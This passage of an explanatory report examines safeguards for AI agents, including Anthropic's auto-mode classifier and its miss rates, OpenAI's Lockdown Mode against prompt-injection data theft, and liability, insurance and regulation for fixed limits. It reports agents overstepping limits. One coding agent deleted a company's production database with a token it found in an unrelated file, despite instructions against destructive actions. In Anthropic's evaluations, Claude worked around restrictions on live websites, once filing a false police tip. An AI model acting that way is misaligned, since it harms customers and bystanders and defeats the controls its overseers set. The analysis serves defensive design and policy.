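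*Auto mode* replaces most of the prompts with a trained classifier. Written rules still apply first, allowing tools that only read or search and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can undo. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

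Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Auto mode remained optional for large companies while their administrators reviewed it, though Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. In October, it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic published the error rates below. The first three come from the original version of the classifier, and the last two from later tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied the attacks in the last row.

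| Test material | Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Dangerous action allowed | 11% |
| Apollo's artificial attacks, after improvements | Dangerous action allowed | 7% |

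Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

The comparison with human approval comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run even if the tester approved. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

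Using the prompts as well as the classifier would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943, because testers refused just six commands that the classifier allowed. However, the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. A developer about to change a live customer database would probably read the prompt more carefully. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

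Real sessions showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

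In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks, so nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models' training. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode that reviews actions automatically. In the same test, that mode cut the success rate of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, though OpenAI released a newer version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

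Anthropic says it made the change because auto mode is at least as safe as what users were doing and interrupts them less. The company also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping, because they make its models more useful. Among business customers, users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes than others, although the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt it. When it announced the new default, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing, which removed one reason to turn the classifier off.

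This is the best-documented case of a firm replacing a written safeguard because it wasn't working. But a permission prompt is an unusually weak written rule, since it leaves every decision to a tired human. A sandbox is stronger, and Vercel kept its sandbox when it deleted most of its agent's tools. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but hard to maintain, because developers must configure each new capability and some tasks need network access. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Anthropic hasn't reported how many users do this, or whether auto mode has led some to stop using sandboxes.

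Some of auto mode's firmest-sounding protections are also learned. Anthropic lists "hard denies", which are actions the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users can add their own. But a trained model still has to recognise that an action is forbidden, so by the retraining test a hard deny is a learned guard with strict instructions. A sandbox, by contrast, can block the network connection without having to classify the action.

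### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI added a strict rule-based safeguard to ChatGPT but left it off by default. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting, which limits how ChatGPT interacts with external systems. OpenAI first offered it to organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

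Lockdown Mode aims to stop data theft through prompt injection. For example, a user might ask ChatGPT to compare a confidential contract with advice on a web page that contains hidden instructions to send the contract to an attacker. Those instructions may deceive the model, but the attacker gets the contract only if ChatGPT has a way to send it out. Lockdown Mode blocks most of the ways to do that. ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. It can't download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor can't use the network. The mode also turns off some features completely, including deep research, which searches many sources to write a report, and agent mode, which carries out tasks online.

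The hidden instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answer. In the example, ChatGPT might give bad advice about the contract even though the contract is never sent elsewhere. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* also warns that data could still escape through connected apps or undiscovered methods. In organisations, administrators decide which apps remain available, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

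Users with personal accounts can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat and leave it on elsewhere. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. OpenAI gives no reason for that exception, but Codex has its own settings for internet access, including an allowlist of websites and limits on the kinds of request it can send. A company that turns on Lockdown Mode to protect its source code would have to configure those settings separately.

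OpenAI says the mode is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it. This is a reasonable way to match protection to risk. Suppose the lost features are worth $20 a month to a user. An executive with a one in 10,000 chance each month of a $1 million theft has an expected loss of $100, so the mode is worth using. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and has a one in 100,000 chance of losing $2,000 has an expected loss of two cents, which is far less than the features are worth.

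The calculation changes when the data belong to other people. An accountant might keep the records of 200 clients in ChatGPT, each of whom would lose $2,000 in a theft. At a risk of one in 10,000 a month, the clients' combined expected loss is $40 a month, twice what the mode would cost the accountant. An accountant who counts only their own possible loss of $2,000 would expect to lose 20 cents a month and leave the mode off. The clients can't turn it on and probably don't know it exists.

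A less favourable reading is that OpenAI makes users give up the ChatGPT features it promotes most to get the guarantee. Turning it on for everyone would make ChatGPT compare worse with its rivals. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an attacker needs a live connection. But personal users get one switch for many restrictions, while administrators can choose individual apps and actions. A personal user who wants to block everything except one trusted calendar therefore has less control, which suggests that OpenAI could reduce the loss by offering finer settings.

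Risk-matching seems to better explain why the full mode is off by default, but it doesn't explain why ordinary users get so little between full access and lockdown. OpenAI currently labels some network features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them. It plans to remove each label once safeguards have improved enough. OpenAI hasn't published how many people use Lockdown Mode or how often it has prevented a theft, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who need it have turned it on.

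### The deleted database

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane) is the founder's account of the incident. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the backups that PocketOS relied on.

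Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. People were arriving to collect cars at rental offices that had no record of who they were.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. After the deletion, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. Because a language model generated the list after the event, it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted, but it helps confirm that the instructions were there and did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the systems that carry out commands. The UK's NCSC gives much the same advice.

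The loss would not have happened if the token had been restricted to managing web addresses, the job it was made for, because it could not then have deleted a volume. Crane says Railway's tokens had no such restrictions and that users had been asking for them for years. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway replied that it did offer narrower tokens, such as ones limited to one project, but admitted that its token-creation process made it easy to end up with one that had full access. A token limited to one project could still have deleted that project's database, so this option was weaker than the one Crane wanted.

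The other missing limit was a delay. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its website, so that a customer who clicked the wrong button could undo it. Commands sent by software took effect at once, and customers' automated scripts relied on that. When agents began to send commands this way, their mistakes could take effect immediately too.

Railway recovered the data within days, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirmed. It also extended the deletion delay to commands sent by software and delayed the deletion of backups. A delay is a written limit that places very little burden on customers, because it refuses nothing. A customer who wants to delete a volume still can, and a mistaken delay means only two more days of storage. Railway made this change in the same week. Changing the tokens would take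 more work and might annoy customers, and Railway promised only to review how users choose a token's level of access.

Other companies changed their own products in response to similar incidents. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma, a database tool, would have no reset command. Removing the command prevents agents from misusing it, but an agent may find another way to delete the data if its access allows.

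Anthropic set a similarly blunt limit on its own work when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In October 2026, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a model had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal. Cutting the connection prevents them without anyone having to predict what a model will do. It probably also makes the evaluations less realistic, a drawback Anthropic can accept more easily in a test than in a product it sells.

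### Written rules as a selling point

Some companies now advertise written rules as a feature. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, promotes "hybrid reasoning" for its agents, which combines fixed rules with a model's decisions. Jayesh Govindarajan, who leads its AI engineering, says customers' tasks tend to either have many good answers or require exact steps with no errors. One online retailer's shopping agent handles both kinds of task. It can be inventive when it recommends products but must be exact about the status of an order.

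Salesforce also has non-configurable protections, which customers can't edit or even see, such as blocks on offensive language. These are a stronger commitment than an optional setting, because a customer under pressure to improve its sales figures can't turn them off. However, Salesforce says some of its protections are hidden prompts, which rely on a model to follow them, so a non-configurable protection can still be a learned one.

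Other people quoted by Salesforce describe pressure from inside the companies that buy agents. Matt Fisher of the consulting firm Deloitte said executives ask for an agent with total freedom, then change their minds after hearing from their legal and compliance departments. Louise Barrere of Accenture said some clients give agents wide freedom in internal trials and add restrictions before customers use them. For example, a claims system may pay small sums by itself and send larger ones to a person, like the $200 refund limit. These consultants help companies set up such systems, but their account is plausible because a company that pays a wrong claim bears the loss.

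Amazon's policy gate is more clearly a non-learned component. Its sale shows that Amazon expects some companies to pay for fixed limits. Neither Amazon's announcements nor Salesforce's article reports how many customers use the written rules, how strict those rules are, or how many harmful actions they have stopped.

### Is the market correcting itself?

Railway's new delay is good evidence that a company will sometimes add a written limit without a regulator telling it to. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The loss was large and sudden, its cause was easy to trace, and the victim was a paying customer who publicised it widely on social media. Railway had also already built the delay for its website, so it could quickly use it elsewhere.

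Many of the companies that write about these failures also sell the remedy. In its article on the deletion, Railway promotes its own agent and its connection for outside agents, which it says make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". A fixed list of tools limits what an agent can do, but the agent could still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Snowflake, which sells data storage, used the same kind of incident to advertise backup protection in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026). Prisma's new version gives developers a reason to upgrade. Anthropic paid for most of the research that compares its classifier favourably with human approval.

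These remedies can still be useful when the companies offering them have a commercial interest, and competition to sell safeguards is one way a market could correct itself. But commercial interest also affects which cases become public. Companies have good reason to announce limits they add but little reason to disclose those they remove. NEDA, for example, says Cass never told it about the change to Tessa. A count of published cases would therefore make restored rules look more common than they are.

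Companies also made corrections mostly when a paying customer had lost something. PocketOS complained to Railway, warned other customers and consulted a lawyer. The people who came to collect their rental cars that Saturday had no contract with Railway or Cursor, and most had probably never heard of either.

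## Who pays for the harm: liability, insurance and buyers

The companies that could have prevented the PocketOS deletion probably bore little of the harm it caused to people renting cars. A firm that counts only the losses it will pay for may drop a safeguard that would prevent more in total losses than it costs.

In the earlier worked example, a gate costs $35,000 a month and prevents $50,000 of harm, a net gain of $15,000. Suppose the firm bears only 20% of the harm. The gate then saves the firm $10,000, so dropping it leaves the firm $25,000 a month better off and everyone else $40,000 worse off. If *s* is the firm's share of the harm, the gate pays for itself only when

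*s* × $50,000 ≥ $35,000,

which means a share of at least 70%.

A firm can end up paying for only a small share of the harm it causes, even when the law makes it liable for all of it. If half the victims notice the harm, half of those make a claim, and four-fifths of the claimants win and collect, the firm pays for 20% of the harm. Even if 90% of cases get through each of four stages (noticing, claiming, proving and collecting), the firm pays for only 66%.

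With a cheaper gate, the firm needs to bear a smaller share of the harm for the gate to be worth keeping. The narrower version, which checks only calls that move money or delete data, costs $19,000 and is worth keeping once that share reaches 38%. Reducing false blocks lowers a gate's cost, so it can do as much to keep the gate in place as raising the firm's share.

### Hidden quality and the race to launch

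Customers who bear the harm would gladly pay for the gate, but only if they can tell it is there. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

Suppose the gate is worth $50,000 a month to a buyer and costs the seller $35,000. A buyer who could see it would agree to a price between the two. If buyers know only that half of all sellers have a gate, they will pay $25,000 extra for any agent, and a seller with a gate loses $10,000. Even if every seller started with a gate, any of them could drop it, charge the same price and save $35,000. This makes the problem worse than in Akerlof's model, where owners can't change the quality of their cars. Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licences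 could counteract the problem. Liability works like a guarantee imposed by law, and certification resembles a licence.

Competition to launch first adds another cost. If building the gate delays a product by two months, and each month's lead is worth $60,000 in customers who would otherwise go to a rival, the delay costs the firm $120,000. Even for a firm that pays for all the harm, that cancels eight months of the gate's net benefit. Much of the $120,000 is not a loss to society, because the rival gains those customers. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported such an allegation against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, claim that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

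### Negligence

In most legal systems, a firm that carelessly injures someone has to pay. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. The owner should have taken a precaution, Hand reasoned, if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the resulting loss. Courts seldom put numbers into the formula, but it captures the comparison they make.

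For the gate, *B* is $35,000 and *P* × *L* is $50,000, so leaving it out would be negligent. If the gate wrongly blocked 1% of calls, *B* would be $55,000 and the firm could defend leaving it out. The victim's lawyer would then propose the narrower gate, because a firm that rejected a costly safeguard is still negligent if it ignored a cheap one.

Hand's test is hard for a court to apply when failures are rare. The firm knows how often its agent goes wrong and how many harmless calls a gate would block, while the victim knows about only one accident. The court also sees the case after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. Courts use the test only to decide whether the firm was careless. If most victims never sue, a firm that would lose every case may still pay for only a fifth of the harm. When one harm in five leads to payment, courts could offset this by awarding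 five times the loss. US juries can award punitive damages, but usually only for conduct much worse than carelessness.

### Design defects in American courts

In many US states, a product's maker can also be liable for a *design defect* without proof that anyone was careless. Courts commonly ask whether the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test often depends on whether the maker could have used a *reasonable alternative design*, a safer version that was practical, didn't cost too much and didn't make the product much less useful.

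A policy gate looks like a strong candidate. Amazon already sells one, so a defendant would struggle to call it impractical. AWS warns that the parameters a model writes into tool calls can carry attacks, and that a prompt injection may set off a flood of calls if a firm treats rate limits only as a way to control costs. Causation is easy to show, because the victim's expert can run the logged call through the proposed rule and see whether the rule blocks it. The defendant's best reply would be that the gate makes the product less useful. A court would be unlikely to call a gate reasonable if it left a messaging agent able to finish only one task in seven.

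American product liability law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so a retailer whose AI agent pays a false claim would have to rely on its contract with the agent's seller to recover the money. The main cases against AI firms concern deaths, where the alternative design is harder to define.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that product liability covers tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the design-defect claim. She also let a wrongful-death claim proceed but dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over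 teen suicide* (2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the ruling as rejecting the blanket argument about software and extending to chatbots reasoning that courts had applied to the design of social media. According to Mondaq, whether the chatbot was a product is still an open question. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so nobody had to prove that a safer design existed.

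Courts disagree about what counts as a product under product liability law. A California state court ruled that social media platforms do not, but let the plaintiffs' negligence claims go ahead. The Raines, who are suing OpenAI in a California state court, have prepared for either answer. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn both as strict product liability and as negligence.

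The Raines propose an alternative design in which ChatGPT must end conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, and they point to OpenAI's own software as evidence that this was practical. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. The law firm Tyson & Mendes writes that OpenAI's moderation system reportedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages, some with over 90% confidence, but that allegedly no safety mechanism acted on the flags. The family also alleges that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations, and that the company dropped this requirement shortly before launching GPT-4o.

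Both the flagging system and the instruction were probably learned guards under the retraining test. There was no written rule that acted on the flags, though such a rule would not have helped anyone whose messages the system failed to flag. OpenAI could also argue that ending the conversation may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to. Passing the conversation to a trained person might be better, but it costs far more than adding a rule to the code.

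OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause the harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its position that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. In another case, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. When harm results from a person's decision, replaying a log can't show what that person would have done if the chatbot had stopped.

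The number of cases is growing quickly. In a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin, the plaintiffs propose similar alternatives, including real refusal or termination and guardrails already in use elsewhere (McGuireWoods, 2025). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text.

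No American court appears to have decided yet whether leaving out a non-learned safety check made a chatbot or software agent defective. Lawsuits still give firms a reason to add such checks, because defending a case is expensive and a jury might side with the plaintiffs, as one did in the $243 million Autopilot verdict against Tesla. But firms can't tell from these cases which checks would be enough.

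### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Under its original wording, neither the old rules nor the new ones covered products launched on that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap by starting the new rules a day earlier.

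Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove the damage, a defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider everything relevant, including the design, foreseeable use and misuse, cybersecurity requirements, and the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so a victim can't win just by showing that a rival's agent has a gate, though a court can weigh that fact along with others.

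The rules on updates directly affect firms that remove safeguards. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, unless the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control. An update can also legally turn a product into a new one if it changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and that increases the risk. Cass's addition of a generative component to the scripted chatbot Tessa would probably have qualified.

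Other rules help victims who can't inspect the software. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and a court can require the manufacturer to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, without having to explain how the AI system works.

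The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to have written limits. If a driver claims that a car accelerated to 70 mph on a 35 mph road, a manufacturer with a validator can produce the rule, the log and the capped command. With only an end-to-end model, it would have to argue from the model's average record, which is weak evidence about one journey.

A firm can't exclude this liability in its terms of use, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce it. If hidden text makes a defective home assistant unlock a door and a burglar smashes the furniture, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming whoever wrote the text. Except in countries that have removed this defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The defence would be hard to use for prompt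 injection, which government agencies have publicly described.

The directive's biggest limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A self-driving car injures a cyclist | Yes |
| A chatbot's dieting advice makes an eating disorder worse | Yes, if a medical expert certifies the harm and the victim proves a defect and its effect |
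| A coding agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless they can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a company's booking records | No, because the data are professional |
| An agent pays a refund to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A thief steals an accountant's client records through a chatbot | Not by itself, because privacy breaches fall under other laws |

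The bottom three rows include many of the harms that policy gates prevent best. The directive therefore supports written checks more in cars and household devices than in business software. Other laws, such as data protection and contract law, may still apply.

A victim may also win against a firm that can't pay. The directive forbids caps on liability, but a start-up with $500,000 in assets can pay at most 10% of a $5 million judgment. EU countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases. These schemes help the victim, but they give the start-up no reason to build a gate unless it has to contribute according to its risk.

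### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when a small firm can't, but it can also weaken the firm's incentive to use the gate. If an insurer covers every claim and charges the same premium with or without the gate, the firm gains nothing when the gate prevents harm.

An insurer can correct this by charging less for a gated product. If the firm would be liable for all $50,000 of harm, the gate saves the insurer $50,000 a month, enough to fund a discount that covers the gate's $35,000 cost. If victims recover only 20% of their losses, the gate saves the insurer $10,000, which is too little to fund a discount that would persuade the firm. Insurance passes on the incentive that liability creates, so it can't make up for missing liability.

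Many insurers have begun to exclude AI losses instead of pricing them. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, issued exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes the broadest of these, an optional addition to general business policies that removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" such exclusions. The law firm Fenwick sees a wider shift away from policies that cover AI without mentioning it. Insurers now sometimes cover AI explicitly but more often exclude it.

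The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for product liability policies removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. The wording takes no account of safeguards, so it excludes an agent behind a strict gate just as it excludes an unguarded one. A chatbot that sends only replies written by people, as Woebot did, would probably fall outside it. The exclusion therefore favours products without generative AI but gives firms that use generative AI no reason to add a gate.

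The effect of a lack of insurance on a firm's incentive to prevent harm depends on the firm's size. A large company without insurance has to pay for harm itself, so it has more reason to prevent it. A small one may go bankrupt, in which case the victim gets little and the firm avoids most of the cost.

An insurer that does want to cover agents needs some way to tell careful firms from careless ones. One candidate is AIUC-1, a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Outside auditors check a firm's controls, and AIUC runs its own recurring tests before it issues a certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the standard's July 2026 text. These are the parts most relevant to written limits:

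| Control | Core or optional | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| D003, tool calls | Core | Approved functions only, checks on parameters before execution, rate limits and transaction caps |
| D003, tool calls | Optional | Human approval for sensitive operations |
| B006, agent actions | Core | Technical limits on which services an agent can reach |
| B006, agent actions | Optional | Sandboxes, and a check of each tool call against written policy before it runs |
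| B005, input filtering | Core | Automated moderation tools that screen inputs |
| E004, accountability | Core | A named person to approve changes such as adding or removing guardrails |

None of these controls explicitly requires a non-learned component, but some are hard to meet without one. For example, an auditor could reasonably reject a transaction cap written only in a system prompt, because a prompt can't enforce the cap and AIUC lists software configuration as evidence that a firm validates tool calls. However, the control that most resembles a policy gate is optional, and a learned guard could satisfy the input filtering control.

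E004 is the control aimed most directly at the removal of safety components. A certified firm can still remove its gate, but someone has to sign for the decision, and a victim's lawyer may later read the record. D004 adds outside tests of tool calls, which the controls catalogue myctrl.tools lists as mandatory every three months.

In its example of an unauthorised refund, AIUC leaves the final decision to the institution that uses the agent. It acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in certification and says that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety. It also warns that reliance on a few assessors could produce "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepted the same certificate, one flaw in the standard would affect them all.

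### Contracts and security reviews

A business buyer can check quality it can't otherwise see by asking to see the gate. Its reviewers can use published lists of controls to decide what to ask for. Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls* (2026) calls for schema validation, rate limits, access controls and output validation whenever an agent uses a tool. *MCP-interaction zero-trust guardrails*, from FINOS, an open-source group for the financial industry, requires authorisation for every request sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. It also requires rate limits and parameter checks. Neither document explicitly rules out trained models, but ordinary code is well suited to checking schemas and counting requests.

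A contract can turn the answers into obligations. A retailer could require the seller to write the $200 limit into the agreement, let the retailer test it, and give notice before changing it. With a notice clause, NEDA might have learned about the change to Tessa in advance. The buyer should also test its own installation because, as AIUC points out, a seller's certificate doesn't show that a particular customer has configured the agent properly.

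Buyers also put pressure on suppliers by requiring them to carry insurance. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns building firms that the new generative AI exclusion could put them in breach of contracts or affect their bids. A supplier in that position has a reason to buy separate AI cover, and the insurer may then ask about controls.

Bargaining works best when all the harm falls on the buyer or the seller. The gate is worth $15,000 a month to the two together, so they should be able to agree on a price for it, whichever of them is liable under the contract. Small customers can rarely bargain. Suppose a seller charges $2,000 a month and its standard terms cap its liability at one year's fees. If the agent causes $600,000 of harm in a year, the seller pays at most $24,000, or 4%. The EU directive overrides such a cap for an injured person, but not for a company's financial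 losses.

A contract also does little to protect people who never signed it, such as the clients of an accountant who uses ChatGPT. Large buyers such as banks may ask for protection on their customers' behalf, mainly because regulators and courts can make them pay when customers lose money.

### When paperwork is cheaper than protection

Courts, insurers and buyers can inspect documents more cheaply than they can measure rare failures, which can reward firms for looking careful. Suppose removing the gate would add $50,000 a month in harm, and the firm expects to bear 80% of it, or $40,000. The gate costs $35,000 a month, so the firm keeps it. A consultant then offers policies, training records and a certificate for $3,000 a month, which would persuade enough courts of the firm's care to cut its share to 60%, or $30,000. The firm can now drop the gate and pay $33,000 in total, saving $2,000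 a month while the agent causes $50,000 more harm.

Negligence law is most exposed to this because it judges the firm's conduct. Under the EU directive, evidence of careful procedures is no defence if the product was defective, though it may help a firm argue that the product was not defective.

Liability can also discourage firms from keeping useful records. The 377 flagged messages are among the Raines' most damaging evidence, and a company that had never scanned the conversations would have had no count to disclose. A firm that logs every refusal learns where its agent goes wrong, but it also creates proof that it knew about those errors. The EU rules reduce this temptation by presuming a product defective if it lacks legally required logging, but not if it lacks only voluntary logging.

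Anyone who counts a written limit in a firm's favor can ask for a test as well as a policy document. An auditor can submit the $340 refund through every route the agent has to the payment system, and repeat the test after each update.

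## Regulation that would keep fixed limits in place

Before anyone is hurt, a regulator can require every firm to keep a fixed limit and show that it works. Under liability alone, a firm can drop the $35,000 gate if it expects to pay for too little of the harm to justify keeping it. A firm that keeps the gate may lose customers to a cheaper or faster rival, but a rule requiring the gate across the industry removes that disadvantage.

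### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature that wants to stop agents from making large unauthorised payments could require a specific component, such as code outside the model that refuses any payment above a set limit. Defining that code by something like the retraining test would exclude learned guards, whereas a requirement for "automated controls" would let firms use a classifier instead. Every firm would have to pay for the component, including firms whose agents would never have made the mistake, and a firm could comply while setting the limit so high, for example at $1 million, that it offers little protection.

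The law could instead require a result, such as no more than one unauthorised payment in 100,000 requests, and let firms choose the method. Firms would then keep the gate only if it were the cheapest way to get that result. A firm could use a learned guard, but by the 3/*n* rule it would need 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the guard met the standard, and attackers might not behave like the testers. A complete ban on unauthorised payments would favour a written limit without requiring one, because no number of trials could prove that a learned guard complied.

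A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a firm gives the regulator to show that its product is safe enough for a particular use. The firm may replace its gate with a learned guard if it can show that the guard will do the same job, so a safety case preserves the reasoning behind the gate but may not keep the gate in place. Both sides need experts to write and assess the argument, and producing the document can become the goal. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

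The least demanding option is to require firms to disclose when they remove a protection. NEDA would then have known about the change to Tessa, but Cass could still have made it. A firm that replaces a written rule with a learned guard might argue that it has removed nothing, so the law would also have to cover replacements and weaker settings. A duty that applies only to removals could also discourage firms from adding protections. Requiring firms to regularly list their current protections would avoid this, although a very detailed list could help attackers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. But those frameworks are company policies on severe risks, and a firm could remove a filter from one product without changing them.

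### The market access rule

The clearest precedent for a required component comes from the stock market, where firms competed on speed and a safety check took time. Only member brokers can trade directly on an exchange. By 2010, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's identification code. Some of those orders went straight to the exchange without any check by the broker, which was known as "naked" access. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to end the practice, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US share trading.

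An automated trader could place more than 1,000 orders a second. At 1,000 a second, a faulty program ordering 300 shares at $20 a share each time would place $720 million of orders in two minutes. In 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly drove Google's share price down by 93%. Some brokers refused to offer naked access, which lets customers' orders skip the broker's checks, because of such risks, but the SEC feared that competition would force them to. A broker that skips the checks has an advantage only until its rivals skip them too, and then they all carry the extra risk.

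The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must control these checks, because a customer who controlled the limits would be policing itself. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that can edit the file containing its own refund limit. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them.

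The SEC made brokers mainly responsible for the checks, though some commenters wanted the exchanges to run them. Brokers were already legally responsible for every order sent under their identifying code. Regulators writing a rule for AI agents would need to make a similar choice about who must provide the limits. The PocketOS deletion involved a model developer, a coding-tool company and a hosting company, and each could have expected another to provide the limit.

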